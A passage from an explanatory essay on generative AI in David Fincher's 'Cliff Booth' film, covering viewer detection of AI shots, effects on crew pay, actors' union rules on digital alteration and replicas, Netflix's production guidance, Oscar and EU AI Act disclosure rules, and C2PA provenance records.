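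According to Lambie, Fincher has called the debate a "culture war" that "has nothing to do with movies". The label experiments give him some support, because some of the hostility would probably remain even if every shot were flawless. But the *Next Best Picture* critic and Tomasso were reacting to a screening, before much public dispute could influence them. They may already have been suspicious, since Bloomberg had linked AI to a Brad Pitt film in March. Even so, a critic who finds a shot distracting is criticizing the movie, however the shot was made. Other critics at the early screenings didn't mention AI, which surprised Tomasso, so the faults were either easy to miss or not important to everyone.

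### Why nobody counts the successes

People who say they can always spot a wig are counting only the wigs they spotted. This mistake is sometimes called the toupee fallacy, and it also applies to AI. Suppose a film has 400 shots with AI repairs, of which 20 look bad. A viewer who notices only those 20 will conclude that all the AI in the film looks bad, even though they missed 95% of the repaired shots. Viewers also never learn when they have wrongly blamed AI, because films don't label the shots that used it. Someone who blames AI for a clumsy stunt shot therefore becomes more confident that they can spot AI.

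Confidence may also affect whose opinions spread most. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants classified nine AI-generated and nine human-made videos, estimated their own scores, and said how likely they were to share each video. Overconfident participants were more inclined to share. Sharing a video isn't the same as posting an accusation about a film, but if the pattern carries over, accusations about *Cliff Booth* would come disproportionately from people who overestimate their ability to spot AI.

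The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?* says that the early AI images in Steven Soderbergh's documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview* could pass for generic stock footage. It describes the later ones, with people walking on water and floating through the sky, as so crude that the critic could practically guess the prompts. A viewer who didn't know about the AI might have remembered only the later images.

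Fincher's defence has the opposite weakness, because he knows how many repairs his team made but isn't well placed to count the ones that failed. He approved them all, and a director who has watched a shot hundreds of times may stop seeing what a stranger notices on the first viewing. Unless the production releases the shots from before and after the work, outsiders can verify his invisible repairs no more easily than the faults Tomasso reported.

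## What would change for actors and crew?

If Fincher's plan worked, actors would repeat scenes fewer times and everyone on set could go home earlier. But most film workers are paid by the hour or day, so a production could hire the same people and still pay them much less. The rules on digital work in American actors' union contract protect them fairly well when software invents a performance, but much less when software changes one they gave, which is most of what Fincher has described.

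### The same people for fewer days

According to The A.V. Club, Fincher called industrialising film "the greatest disservice that's ever been done to cinema" on the same podcast where he complained about eighty-person sets. He said he is "not anti-paying people to do work", but complained that for a century the industry has responded to every serious problem by adding manpower.

In the same interview he imagined a production that would "hire all the same people". The two positions are compatible if he meant the people who make things by hand, such as set builders and wigmakers, and wants fewer people around the camera, or if he would hire everyone for a shorter time. They conflict over location work. The A.V. Club reports that he wants AI to remove the need to move trailers, cameras and other gear to locations, and productions now hire drivers to do that.

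His wish for ten-hour days is easier to support. Long hours became a cause among film crews in 1997, when Brent Hershman, an assistant cameraman on *Pleasantville*, fell asleep at the wheel and died after a 19-hour day. In 2021, members of IATSE, the main union for American film crews, authorised a strike partly over rest periods. The A.V. Club reports that Fincher and Pitt both wanted a shorter schedule on *Cliff Booth* to make the shoot less physically demanding.

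Shorter days reduce the crew's pay, though, unless hourly rates rise. Under California's usual overtime rule, a worker earns one and a half times the basic wage for the ninth through twelfth hours. A 12-hour day therefore pays 8 + (4 × 1.5) = 14 hours of basic wages, and a 10-hour day pays 8 + (2 × 1.5) = 11. The table shows the effect on somebody who now works 100 days of 12 hours on a film.

| Schedule | Hours worked | Hours of basic wages earned | Change in pay |
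|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days of 12 hours | 1,200 | 1,400 | – |
| 120 days of 10 hours | 1,200 | 1,320 | −6% |
| 100 days of 10 hours | 1,000 | 1,100 | −21% |
| 80 days of 10 hours | 800 | 880 | −37% |

Fincher doesn't need AI for the 120-day schedule, but the production has to pay for 20 more days of equipment and locations. To finish in 100 shorter days, he would have to save a sixth of the working hours. If software also let him skip enough setups to finish in 80, he could hire everyone he hires now and pay each of them 37% less. Guarantees and penalties in union contracts would change the exact figures. Workers who can easily find another job might welcome the free weeks. The rest would do better if Netflix paid them the same weekly wage for shorter days, but a promise about hiring doesn't commit the company to that.

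### Who gains work and who loses it?

Lip replacement mostly moves work from the sound department to visual effects. Fincher reported only four or five days of ADR, so the sound staff who run those sessions probably had fewer to run. Dialogue editors still have to search the takes for the best reading, and someone has to correct the lips. His figure doesn't show how many sessions AI saved, because that depends on how much ADR he would have ordered without it.

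Generated close-ups would have a much bigger effect on the set. If a scene needs only its master shot, there is less work for camera assistants, electricians, grips (who rig and move equipment), make-up artists and the stand-ins who hold the actors' places. Extras also lose paid days.

The effect on actors would depend on how they are paid. A star on a flat fee would lose no pay by running a scene 25 times instead of 125. Actors with small parts are often paid by the day, and the union minimum was $1,246 a day when Fincher was filming. An actor earning that minimum would lose $2,492 if AI-generated coverage shortened their job from four days to two.

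Fixing missed focus or stray hair with AI would save takes, but probably few people would lose whole days of work. It could take some pressure off the focus puller, the camera assistant who keeps the actors in focus. It could also lead producers to hire a cheaper one.

VFX artists would get more tasks and spend less time on each. In July 2025, Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that generative AI had helped finish a shot of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than ordinary tools would have. He added that the series couldn't have afforded the shot otherwise. If he is right, the artists on that shot did not lose work to AI.

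AI could, however, reduce artists' work on repairs that a production was going to pay for anyway. Suppose a film needs 300 repairs at 20 hours each, or 6,000 hours of work. If AI cuts each repair to two hours, the director would have to order 3,000 repairs to keep the artists equally busy, an average of two per shot in a film of 1,500 shots.

If AI makes effects cheaper, Fincher might order more of them than most directors would, as he did with split screens once they became cheap. But the split-screen work also moved from an outside company to his own cutting room, and effects companies could lose business in the same way even if the number of effects rises.

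Stunt performers could also lose work. If a model generated a fall that a double would otherwise have performed, the double would lose a day's pay, whatever the production owed the actor whose likeness it used.

### Measured losses and forecasts

Film employment has fallen sharply in Los Angeles, but the figures do not measure the effect of AI. The county had about 142,000 film and television jobs in 2022 and about 100,000 at the end of 2024. FilmLA, which coordinates filming permits there, counted about 16% fewer days of location shooting in 2025 than in 2024. Over the same years, actors and writers went on strike, studios ordered fewer programmes, and productions moved to places with better tax incentives, all of which reduce work in Los Angeles regardless of AI.

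Technicolor, which owned the visual effects company MPC, ran out of money in February 2025. Its management blamed a slow recovery from the pandemic, an expensive corporate separation and the writers' strike.

Researchers could measure the effect of AI by comparing the hours each department worked on similar productions made with and without it. Netflix is unusually well placed to do this because many of its productions have used AI.

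The best-known forecast comes from the consultancy CVL Economics, which surveyed 300 entertainment executives in late 2023. Three quarters said generative AI had already helped their divisions cut or merge jobs, and about a third expected it to displace sound editors within three years. That period is nearly over, so the prediction could soon be checked against payroll records. The findings reflect the executives' own impressions, and one of the groups that commissioned the survey, the Animation Guild, represents workers with a stake in the answer.

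Crews have little contractual protection if such forecasts come true. Under IATSE's 2024 agreement with the studios, no employee has to write AI prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee, but the agreement does not stop producers from scheduling fewer days. Actors can bargain over the use of their faces and voices, while electricians have no comparable right over how a scene is lit. The union can seek stronger terms when the agreement expires in July 2027. Most American VFX artists work without a union contract.

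The self-described VFX worker whom Landymore quotes complains about how much AI is on the screen and does not mention jobs. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, had discussed jobs in May, six months before the dispute. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, he acknowledged his members' fear that widespread use of digital replicas and invented performers would severely reduce work for working-class actors. He told them that studios are also uncertain about AI, and that this uncertainty is a deterrent.

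### What does the actors' contract require?

The rules on digital work came out of the 2023 actors' strike and are set out in SAG-AFTRA's memorandum, *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023). Its main distinction is between altering a recorded performance and using a replica.

A producer generally needs an actor's consent to digitally alter a recorded performance. The consent must be "clear and conspicuous", describe the change in reasonably specific terms, and be separately signed or initialed. No consent is needed if the picture or sound "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The contract also exempts changes for cosmetics, wardrobe, timing, speed, continuity, pitch, clarity, "an adjustment in dialogue" and "other similar purposes". Many of the repairs Fincher has described fit one of these exceptions. Fixing a wig, for example, probably counts as a change for cosmetics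 or wardrobe.

The section on alterations sets no payment. If the producer breaks the rules, an arbitrator can award the actor money but can't order the studio to remove the shot.

A producer who uses a digital replica in the film the actor was hired for generally needs consent and has to pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. Using the replica in another film requires new consent and a negotiated fee no lower than the minimum for a day's work. Even then, the contract requires no additional pay if the actor worked under Schedule F, the terms for people on large flat fees. Pitt is presumably in this group, so his personal contract matters more than the union minimum.

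Extras have similar consent rights. If a producer uses an extra's replica in a principal role, the producer must pay the extra the actors' minimum for the days the role would have taken. Producers also can't use replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract requires for a scene. However, the rules don't cover *tiling*, in which an artist repeats footage of the same extras to fill out a crowd.

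Actors can refuse to consent to a digital replica, but SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* confirms that a producer can then decline to hire them. The union responds that actors now get notice and can decide in advance, instead of discovering on set that the production wants a scan. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, adds that the producer must ask again before using the replica in a way the actor hasn't approved.

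### What changed in 2026?

SAG-AFTRA and the studios reached a new four-year agreement on 2 May 2026 (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*). Members ratified it on 4 June with 91.42% in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so the result is weak evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms.

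The table compares the old rules with the new ones, as described in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica built from ordinary footage | Unclear, because the definition of an employment-based replica relied on the actor's physical participation, such as a scan | Same protections as a scanned replica |
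| Alteration that leaves a performance "as scripted" | No limit on which script counts | Only a script the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene |
| Replica the producer did not create, such as one the actor owns | Consent, with the fee open to bargaining | A day's minimum pay or more, plus residuals (payments for later showings) where a live performance would earn them |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent | Consent, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
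| Replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had consented earlier | Barred if its use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Invented performer in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | The performer must also bring "significant additional value" |

Replicas of actors can now be built from ordinary footage, which matters most for Fincher's kind of work. A director who films 25 takes of a scene has plenty of material to build a likeness and no longer needs to send the actor to a scanner.

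The rule on invented performers, which the agreement calls *synthetics*, would apply if a production generated a character in a human role instead of hiring an actor. The producer would have to show that the synthetic adds "significant additional value" that even a replica of a real actor couldn't. TheWrap's sources say the two sides did not define that phrase, so an arbitrator may have to.

The agreement also requires a producer to notify the union after licensing performances to an unaffiliated company to train a commercial, publicly available AI system. Because InterPositive is a Netflix subsidiary, this requirement apparently wouldn't apply if Netflix used its own films to train InterPositive's tools.

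### Joining an actor's reading to another take

Fincher probably doesn't need the actor's consent for the lip replacement he describes. The actor recorded both the sound and the picture, speaking the same line in both takes. The words remain as scripted, and the exceptions for timing and dialogue seem to cover the new lip movements.

An actor could object that the combination changed the meaning. If an editor put a sarcastic reading on a sincere face, the character would appear to lie in a scene the actor played as honest. The actor could argue that this is not "substantially as performed". But the contract says "and/or", so the producer could reply that keeping to the script is enough. I think the producer would usually win.

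A line rewritten after filming is a harder case. Under the 2026 terms, the producer can't rely on a script the actor received after last performing the scene. The producer might still call the new line an "adjustment in dialogue". That would be reasonable for a changed date or street name, but much less so for a confession the character never made on set. If the actor recorded the new line in an ADR session, they at least knew about it.

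### Generating a close-up nobody filmed

Here the actor played the scene, but no camera recorded the close-up. The contract does not directly address this situation. A producer would probably argue that the close-up is an alteration of the master shot and shows the scene substantially as performed. If an arbitrator agreed, the producer would not need the actor's consent or owe anything extra.

The actor could argue that software had made a replica of them and used it to show something that was never filmed. Before 2026, the producer had a good defense if nobody had scanned the actor. The new agreement removes that defense, but the actor would still have to show that the close-up contains something they did not perform.

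That could be hard to prove either way, because an ordinary master shot shows so little of the eyes. A second camera close to the actor would provide the evidence.

The choice of category also affects the actor's income. The actor whose job shrank from four days to two because the production skipped the coverage could claim $2,492 for the missing days if the close-ups count as replicas, but would get nothing for them if the close-ups count as alterations, even though the software replaced the same amount of work. SAG-AFTRA could close this gap by asking for a payment whenever generated coverage replaces filming days.

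### Placing an actor in a scene

If the actor performed the missing part in front of a green screen, the producer has already paid for the work, and adding the figure to the scene is ordinary VFX. If an artist took the figure from another scene in the same film, reusing it is an alteration, and the need for consent would depend on how far the new scene departs from the script and from what the actor did. Moving someone waiting at a bar to the background of a later bar scene might pass as continuity, but making that person a witness to a murder shouldn't.

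If a model generated the actor's movements, the figure is a replica, and the producer should expect to need the actor's consent and to pay for the days saved. The 2023 contract left some doubt even in this case, because its exception for material that remains "as scripted" also covers replicas. A producer could have argued that a scene already in the script needed no further consent, even though the actor never played it. The 2026 wording makes this argument much weaker because it ties the script to the last day the actor performed the scene, and an actor who never performed it has no such day.

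The contract doesn't require an actor's consent for alterations where its older rules allow a double. This matters in a film about a stuntman, because the production might not need Pitt's consent to put his face on a stunt performer if those rules allow a double for the shot.

### What is unknown about consent on *Cliff Booth*

It isn't known whether the actors signed consents for AI work on the film, or how specific any consents were. Fincher probably didn't need consent for the lip replacement and wig repairs. Whether he needed it to insert actors into scenes is the more serious question, and depends on whether they had performed for those scenes.

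It is also unclear whether the old or new definition of "scripted" would apply to a shot that Fincher's team altered in the autumn. Filming ended in January 2026, under the old contract, but the effects work probably continued after the new agreement took effect on 1 July. The talent agents' summary gives a separate starting date for the dubbing rule but not for the new definition.

A lack of complaints from the cast would not show that everyone had agreed. Actors may not know which of their shots were changed with software, and someone with four days' work on a Fincher film has good reasons not to object. Pitt could have negotiated almost any condition, so even a detailed consent agreement from him would show little about what the rest of the cast signed.

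## What must Netflix and filmmakers disclose?

Filmmakers have to tell Netflix about most generative AI that appears in a finished film, but hardly anyone has to tell the audience. No rule requires Netflix or Fincher to publish a list of the altered shots in *Cliff Booth*. European law comes closest to requiring this kind of disclosure, though its requirements are lighter for fiction than for other video.

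### Netflix's rules for its filmmakers

Netflix published guidance on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* reproduces its five conditions:

- The output must not copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own.
- The tools must not store production data, reuse it or train on it.
- The work should happen in a secure company environment where possible.
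- Generated material must be temporary and stay out of the finished film.
- The production must not use AI to replace or create performances, or to do union-covered work, without consent.

A production that meets all five conditions may only need to mention its plans to its Netflix contact. If it doesn't meet one, or is unsure, it has to ask for guidance and may need written approval, according to StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*.

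Lip replacement in a finished film fails the fourth condition because the new mouth is part of what the production delivers. So if Fincher's team followed the guidance, somebody at Netflix knew about it in advance, and the company should have at least a partial record of how *Cliff Booth* used AI. The second condition would apply to the close-ups Fincher imagines if a crew fine-tuned a video model on its own takes. That would be training on production data, so the crew would have to ask first.

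TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* points out that the guidance also covers outside vendors, which is important because effects companies do much of the work on a large film. But Netflix depends on its partners to report what they do. In Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama discusses Netflix's AI content policy with World Trademark Review*, Lezama, a copyright lawyer, says the guidance will only be as effective as the compliance of Netflix's partners.

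Netflix wants partners to use AI "transparently and responsibly", but they report that use to Netflix, not to the audience. The guidance considers the audience in one respect, by telling partners to avoid fabricated material that could be "mistaken for real events", according to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*. Netflix faced that complaint in 2024 over the crime documentary *What Jennifer Did*. BGR's *Netflix is starting to use AI* found signs of AI manipulation in several of the film's photographs, including a woman's malformed left hand, and no disclosure of AI use in the film.

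### What Netflix has said in public

Netflix wrote in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published on 16 July, that its partners had used generative AI in "roughly 300 of our titles" in 2026, mostly in post-production. Most coverage of *Cliff Booth* implies that the figure came out later, and the A.V. Club dated the announcement to October.

You can't tell much about any one film from that total. The letter covers every stage from concept to delivery, so a title could presumably count because of a planning sketch that never reached the screen. It names three productions, *Glory*, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and *The American Experiment*, which used AI for work such as larger crowds, historical battles and establishing shots, but it doesn't mention *Cliff Booth*.

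Netflix was writing for investors, and it stressed speed and cost. Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) put the time savings in its headline. A year earlier, Sarandos was also speaking to investors when he confirmed that *El Eternauta* used AI. Armstrong, writing for City St George's, University of London, quotes a business professor who considered that announcement a milestone for the industry's openness. Netflix did disclose its use of AI, but in both cases it chose examples that supported its case for the technology.

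As far as press reports show, Netflix has said nothing about AI in *Cliff Booth*. The specific uses known so far come from Fincher's interviews.

### The price of InterPositive

The two prices reported for InterPositive measure slightly different things. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) gave a maximum, citing unnamed sources who said Netflix had paid a smaller sum in cash and would pay InterPositive's owners more if the company met performance targets. TheWrap's *Netflix to Pay Up to $600 Million for Ben Affleck's AI Company* reported that Netflix declined to comment.

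The $587 million figure comes from Netflix's quarterly filing (2026), which reports an all-cash acquisition completed in March for about that amount but doesn't name the company. Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says that it acquired InterPositive in the same quarter, and TechRadar's *Netflix shows its love for AI once again* treats the two as the same deal. They almost certainly are, since the filing lists only one completed purchase and the amount fits Bloomberg's description.

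If so, the sellers could still earn about $13 million, though "as much as $600 million" is probably rounded. Part of the difference may also come from American accounting rules, which require a buyer to record a bonus as pay, not as part of the purchase price, if it depends on the sellers staying in their jobs.

Netflix disclosed more about the tools than about the price. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says his team filmed its own training material on a soundstage and built models of filmmaking techniques "rather than performances". This partly answers whose footage InterPositive used. It also makes InterPositive a less obvious source for the lip replacement, although Affleck was describing its early models and its products may have changed since.

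### How AI use became known on other films

Viewers learned about the AI in *The Brutalist* from an interview that its editor, Dávid Jancsó, gave to the trade site RedShark News in January 2025, about three weeks after the American release. He described using AI to correct the actors' Hungarian and generative AI for some architectural images near the end of the film. Academy members were voting on nominations at the time, so the interview quickly became an awards controversy. In his statement defending the performances, Corbet said that artists had drawn the buildings by hand.

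The 2026 cases below come from The A.V. Club.

| Film | Use of AI | Who made it known | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Brutalist*, Brady Corbet | Corrected Hungarian vowels; some architectural images | The editor, January 2025 | An outcry during Oscar voting; three Oscars, including best actor |
| *Ink*, Danny Boyle | Generative AI, in unspecified shots | Boyle, earlier in 2026 | Criticism for using AI |
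| *Animals*, Ben Affleck | Generative AI, in unspecified shots | Affleck, earlier in 2026 | Criticism for using AI |
| *14th*, Ava DuVernay | Animated photographs | DuVernay, who defended it, in 2026 | Criticism for using AI |
| *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, Steven Soderbergh | Generated images to accompany a recorded interview | Soderbergh, in 2026 | Harsh reviews at Cannes; no clear release plan |
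| *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, David Fincher | Lip replacement, wig and eyeline repairs, inserted actors | A credit in the film; Fincher, from 25 November 2026 | Complaints from early viewers |

In most of these cases, the public learned about AI because a filmmaker talked about it. Disclosure therefore depends on which questions journalists ask and how talkative the director is. Boyle and Affleck have admitted using AI, but viewers need more information than that to judge a particular scene.

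Soderbergh was open about using AI, but his generated images were easy to see and widely disliked. The late disclosure about *The Brutalist* did the film little harm, perhaps because the voice corrections were small and nobody had complained about the accents beforehand. Six such different films can't prove a rule, but they suggest that audiences care at least as much about what AI did as about when they heard of it. An announcement from Fincher in October would have left viewers with less to guess about, but it probably wouldn't have made them like the shots.

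DuVernay's case also carries a risk that viewers will mistake invented movement for archive footage. A photograph records one instant, so software that animates it has to invent what happened before and after. In a film about real events, viewers may not realize this unless somebody tells them. The shot of Scott Caan's character falling off a roof doesn't carry the same risk, because viewers know it is fiction.

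### What do the Oscar rules require?

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences first addressed generative AI in its rules in April 2025, after the dispute over *The Brutalist*. It said the tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, and asked voters to consider how central a human was to the creative work. It had reportedly considered requiring disclosure of AI use, but decided against it.

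In May, the Academy announced stricter rules on acting and writing for films released in 2026. A role is eligible for an acting award only if it was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must have human authors. The Academy can ask filmmakers for more information if questions arise about a film's use of AI.

*Cliff Booth* should be eligible for the coming awards because of its run in cinemas. Lip replacement is unlikely to disqualify Pitt, who both acted the scenes and spoke the lines. An actor whose scenes were partly generated with AI would be a harder case, because the rule doesn't specify how much of a role a person has to perform. The Academy could ask Fincher for details, but it doesn't have to publish his answer.

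Voters in the visual effects branch are likely to learn more than the public. Teams whose films are shortlisted for the visual effects award normally show the branch how artists made the main shots, often with before-and-after footage. If *Cliff Booth* competes there, Fincher's team would have a good reason to explain some of the work it has described only in passing.

### What does European law require?

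Article 50 of the EU's AI Act could cover this film. It requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a *deep fake* to disclose that the material is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, before *Cliff Booth* reached cinemas. The EU postponed several other parts of the Act this year but kept that date. A related duty requires companies that supply generative tools to mark the tools' output in a form computers can read. Suppliers whose tools were already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply.

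The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the AI's output inside it, so it could cover a film made in California and streamed in Paris. Whoever had authority over the use of the AI is responsible, which might be Netflix, the production company or an effects company.

For an evidently artistic or fictional work, the Act only requires filmmakers to disclose that generated or altered material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. They don't have to label individual shots or explain what they changed. One sentence about the whole film might be enough.

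It is less clear where that sentence should go. Article 50 requires that people get the information clearly and no later than when they first see the material, so on a literal reading a notice in the closing credits would come too late. Netflix could avoid the problem by putting the sentence on the film's page or in the opening titles. A job title such as "generative consultant" would be a weak substitute, because it doesn't tell viewers that the film contains altered images of real people.

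Whether Fincher's repairs count as deep fakes is also open to argument.

| Change | Is it a deep fake under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Removing a hair or sharpening focus | Probably not, because the picture still shows what happened |
| Fixing a wig or eyeline | Probably not, though a rebuilt face would be a closer case |
| Lip replacement | Arguable, because it shows a real actor's mouth moving in a way it didn't |
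| Placing a filmed actor in another shot | Arguable if AI made the composite |
| Generating an actor's performance | Very likely, if viewers would take it for the actor |

The Act specifically reduces the disclosure duty for fiction, which would make little sense if fiction could never contain a deep fake. That weakens one argument Netflix could make, that nothing in the film "falsely appears" authentic because nobody takes a Tarantino story for the truth. Netflix might have a better argument for shots the team finished before 2 August, though Fincher's podcast remarks suggest some effects work continued into the autumn.

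The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue for the previous year, whichever is higher. Netflix's quarterly figures add up to about $45.2 billion for 2025, so its maximum would be about $1.36 billion. A regulator would have to make any fine proportionate, and would probably not make a missing disclosure about lip movements in a comedy thriller an early priority.

The United States has no equivalent federal rule for films. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-made people who aren't recognisable as any real performer. The law exempts advertising for a film that uses the synthetic performer in the same way, so it probably wouldn't have required a label on the *Cliff Booth* trailer even if AI had made the wagon riders.

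### What would a credit, a log or a provenance record show?

A film credit gives a person's name and job. The credit "generative consultant" suggests that the production paid somebody for advice on generative tools, but that person may have designed a whole sequence or just spent two days comparing software.

Some productions have used their credits to deny using AI. The horror film *Heretic* (2024) ended with a statement that its makers had used no generative AI, and the credits of the series *Pluribus* (2025) included a statement that humans had made it. These statements are clearer than a job title, but viewers still have to trust the producers, who may not know every tool their vendors used.

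A log of altered shots would be far more informative. For lip replacement, it could record that the picture came from take 14 and the sound from take 22, that the same actor performed both, and that software generated the mouth. For an inserted actor, it could record whether the person performed the scene. A one-sentence entry on the backward wagon riders would settle the argument about them.

Effects departments already track their shots in databases, so most of this information should exist. If AI altered 300 shots and an assistant needed five minutes to write a public description of each, the writing would take 25 hours, and lawyers would probably take longer to approve the descriptions.

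A *provenance record* attaches this kind of history to the file itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group founded in 2021 whose first members included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The software writes a list of statements about the file, such as which program edited it and whether a generative model contributed. It then calculates a fingerprint of the file:

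h = H(file)

H is a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number h, often 256 bits long, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one pixel produces a completely different h. The producer digitally signs the statements and the fingerprint together. A viewer's software can recalculate h and check the signature to see who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the file since.

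Streaming complicates this because a player has to start before it has the whole film. The standard lets the producer fingerprint short segments and combine the fingerprints in pairs, level by level, until one number represents them all. A 145-minute film cut into four-second segments has 2,175 segments, which takes 12 levels of pairing. The player therefore needs at most 12 other fingerprints to check that any segment belongs to the signed film.

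The history can also include earlier versions, tracing the finished shot back to the altered frames and then to the camera file. Fincher transferred the digital picture of *Cliff Booth* to film stock and back, and the new scan would carry none of the old file's data. To keep the history intact, his team would have to sign the scan again and state which file it came from.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a provenance record is true, because the signature would still be valid if a studio left out the inserted actors. Social media sites often strip these records from uploaded video, so someone examining the wagon in a clip on X would probably find no record. Provenance records are more useful inside the industry, where Netflix could use them to check what a vendor delivered. Viewers would learn more from a published log in plain language.

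### Should films disclose their AI shots?

The usual argument against disclosure is that filmmakers never listed their other invisible effects. Fincher didn't tell audiences about the split screens in *The Social Network*, and few people felt cheated when his editors later explained them. On this view, AI is another tool, and singling it out makes viewers think something is wrong with a shot they would otherwise have enjoyed.

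The experiments on labelled art support part of that worry. They suggest that voluntary disclosure puts honest filmmakers at a disadvantage to those who keep quiet, which makes a much stronger case for applying the same rule to everyone than for having no rule.

A label saying only "this film used AI" would also soon lose its meaning, because ordinary programs for reducing noise or cutting out a figure now contain AI. It would apply equally to a film with three sharpened shots and one with a generated lead actor, a problem that already exists with Netflix's 300 titles.

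The strongest reason for disclosure is that viewers care whether a person really did what they see. Without a log, viewers may dismiss a real stunt as AI. If a performer made that fall onto the horse in *Cliff Booth*, they are losing credit for it because of the current secrecy. Union consent rules don't solve this problem, because they govern what the producer tells the actor.

The comparison with older effects is most useful for deciding what to disclose. It suggests that filmmakers should disclose effects that change a performance, whatever software the artist used. They would list Armie Hammer's face on Josh Pence's body, lip replacement and any inserted actor, but could leave out the leather jacket in *Se7en*. Split screens are harder to classify because they also affect the acting. Filmmakers could still leave them out, since editors have always controlled timing and listing several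 hundred joins would make the important entries hard to find.

Netflix could meet the European rule with one line before the film and publish the log some weeks after the streaming release. Fincher could reasonably object to explaining the effects while people are watching, but this schedule would give them time to see the film first without looking for signs of AI.
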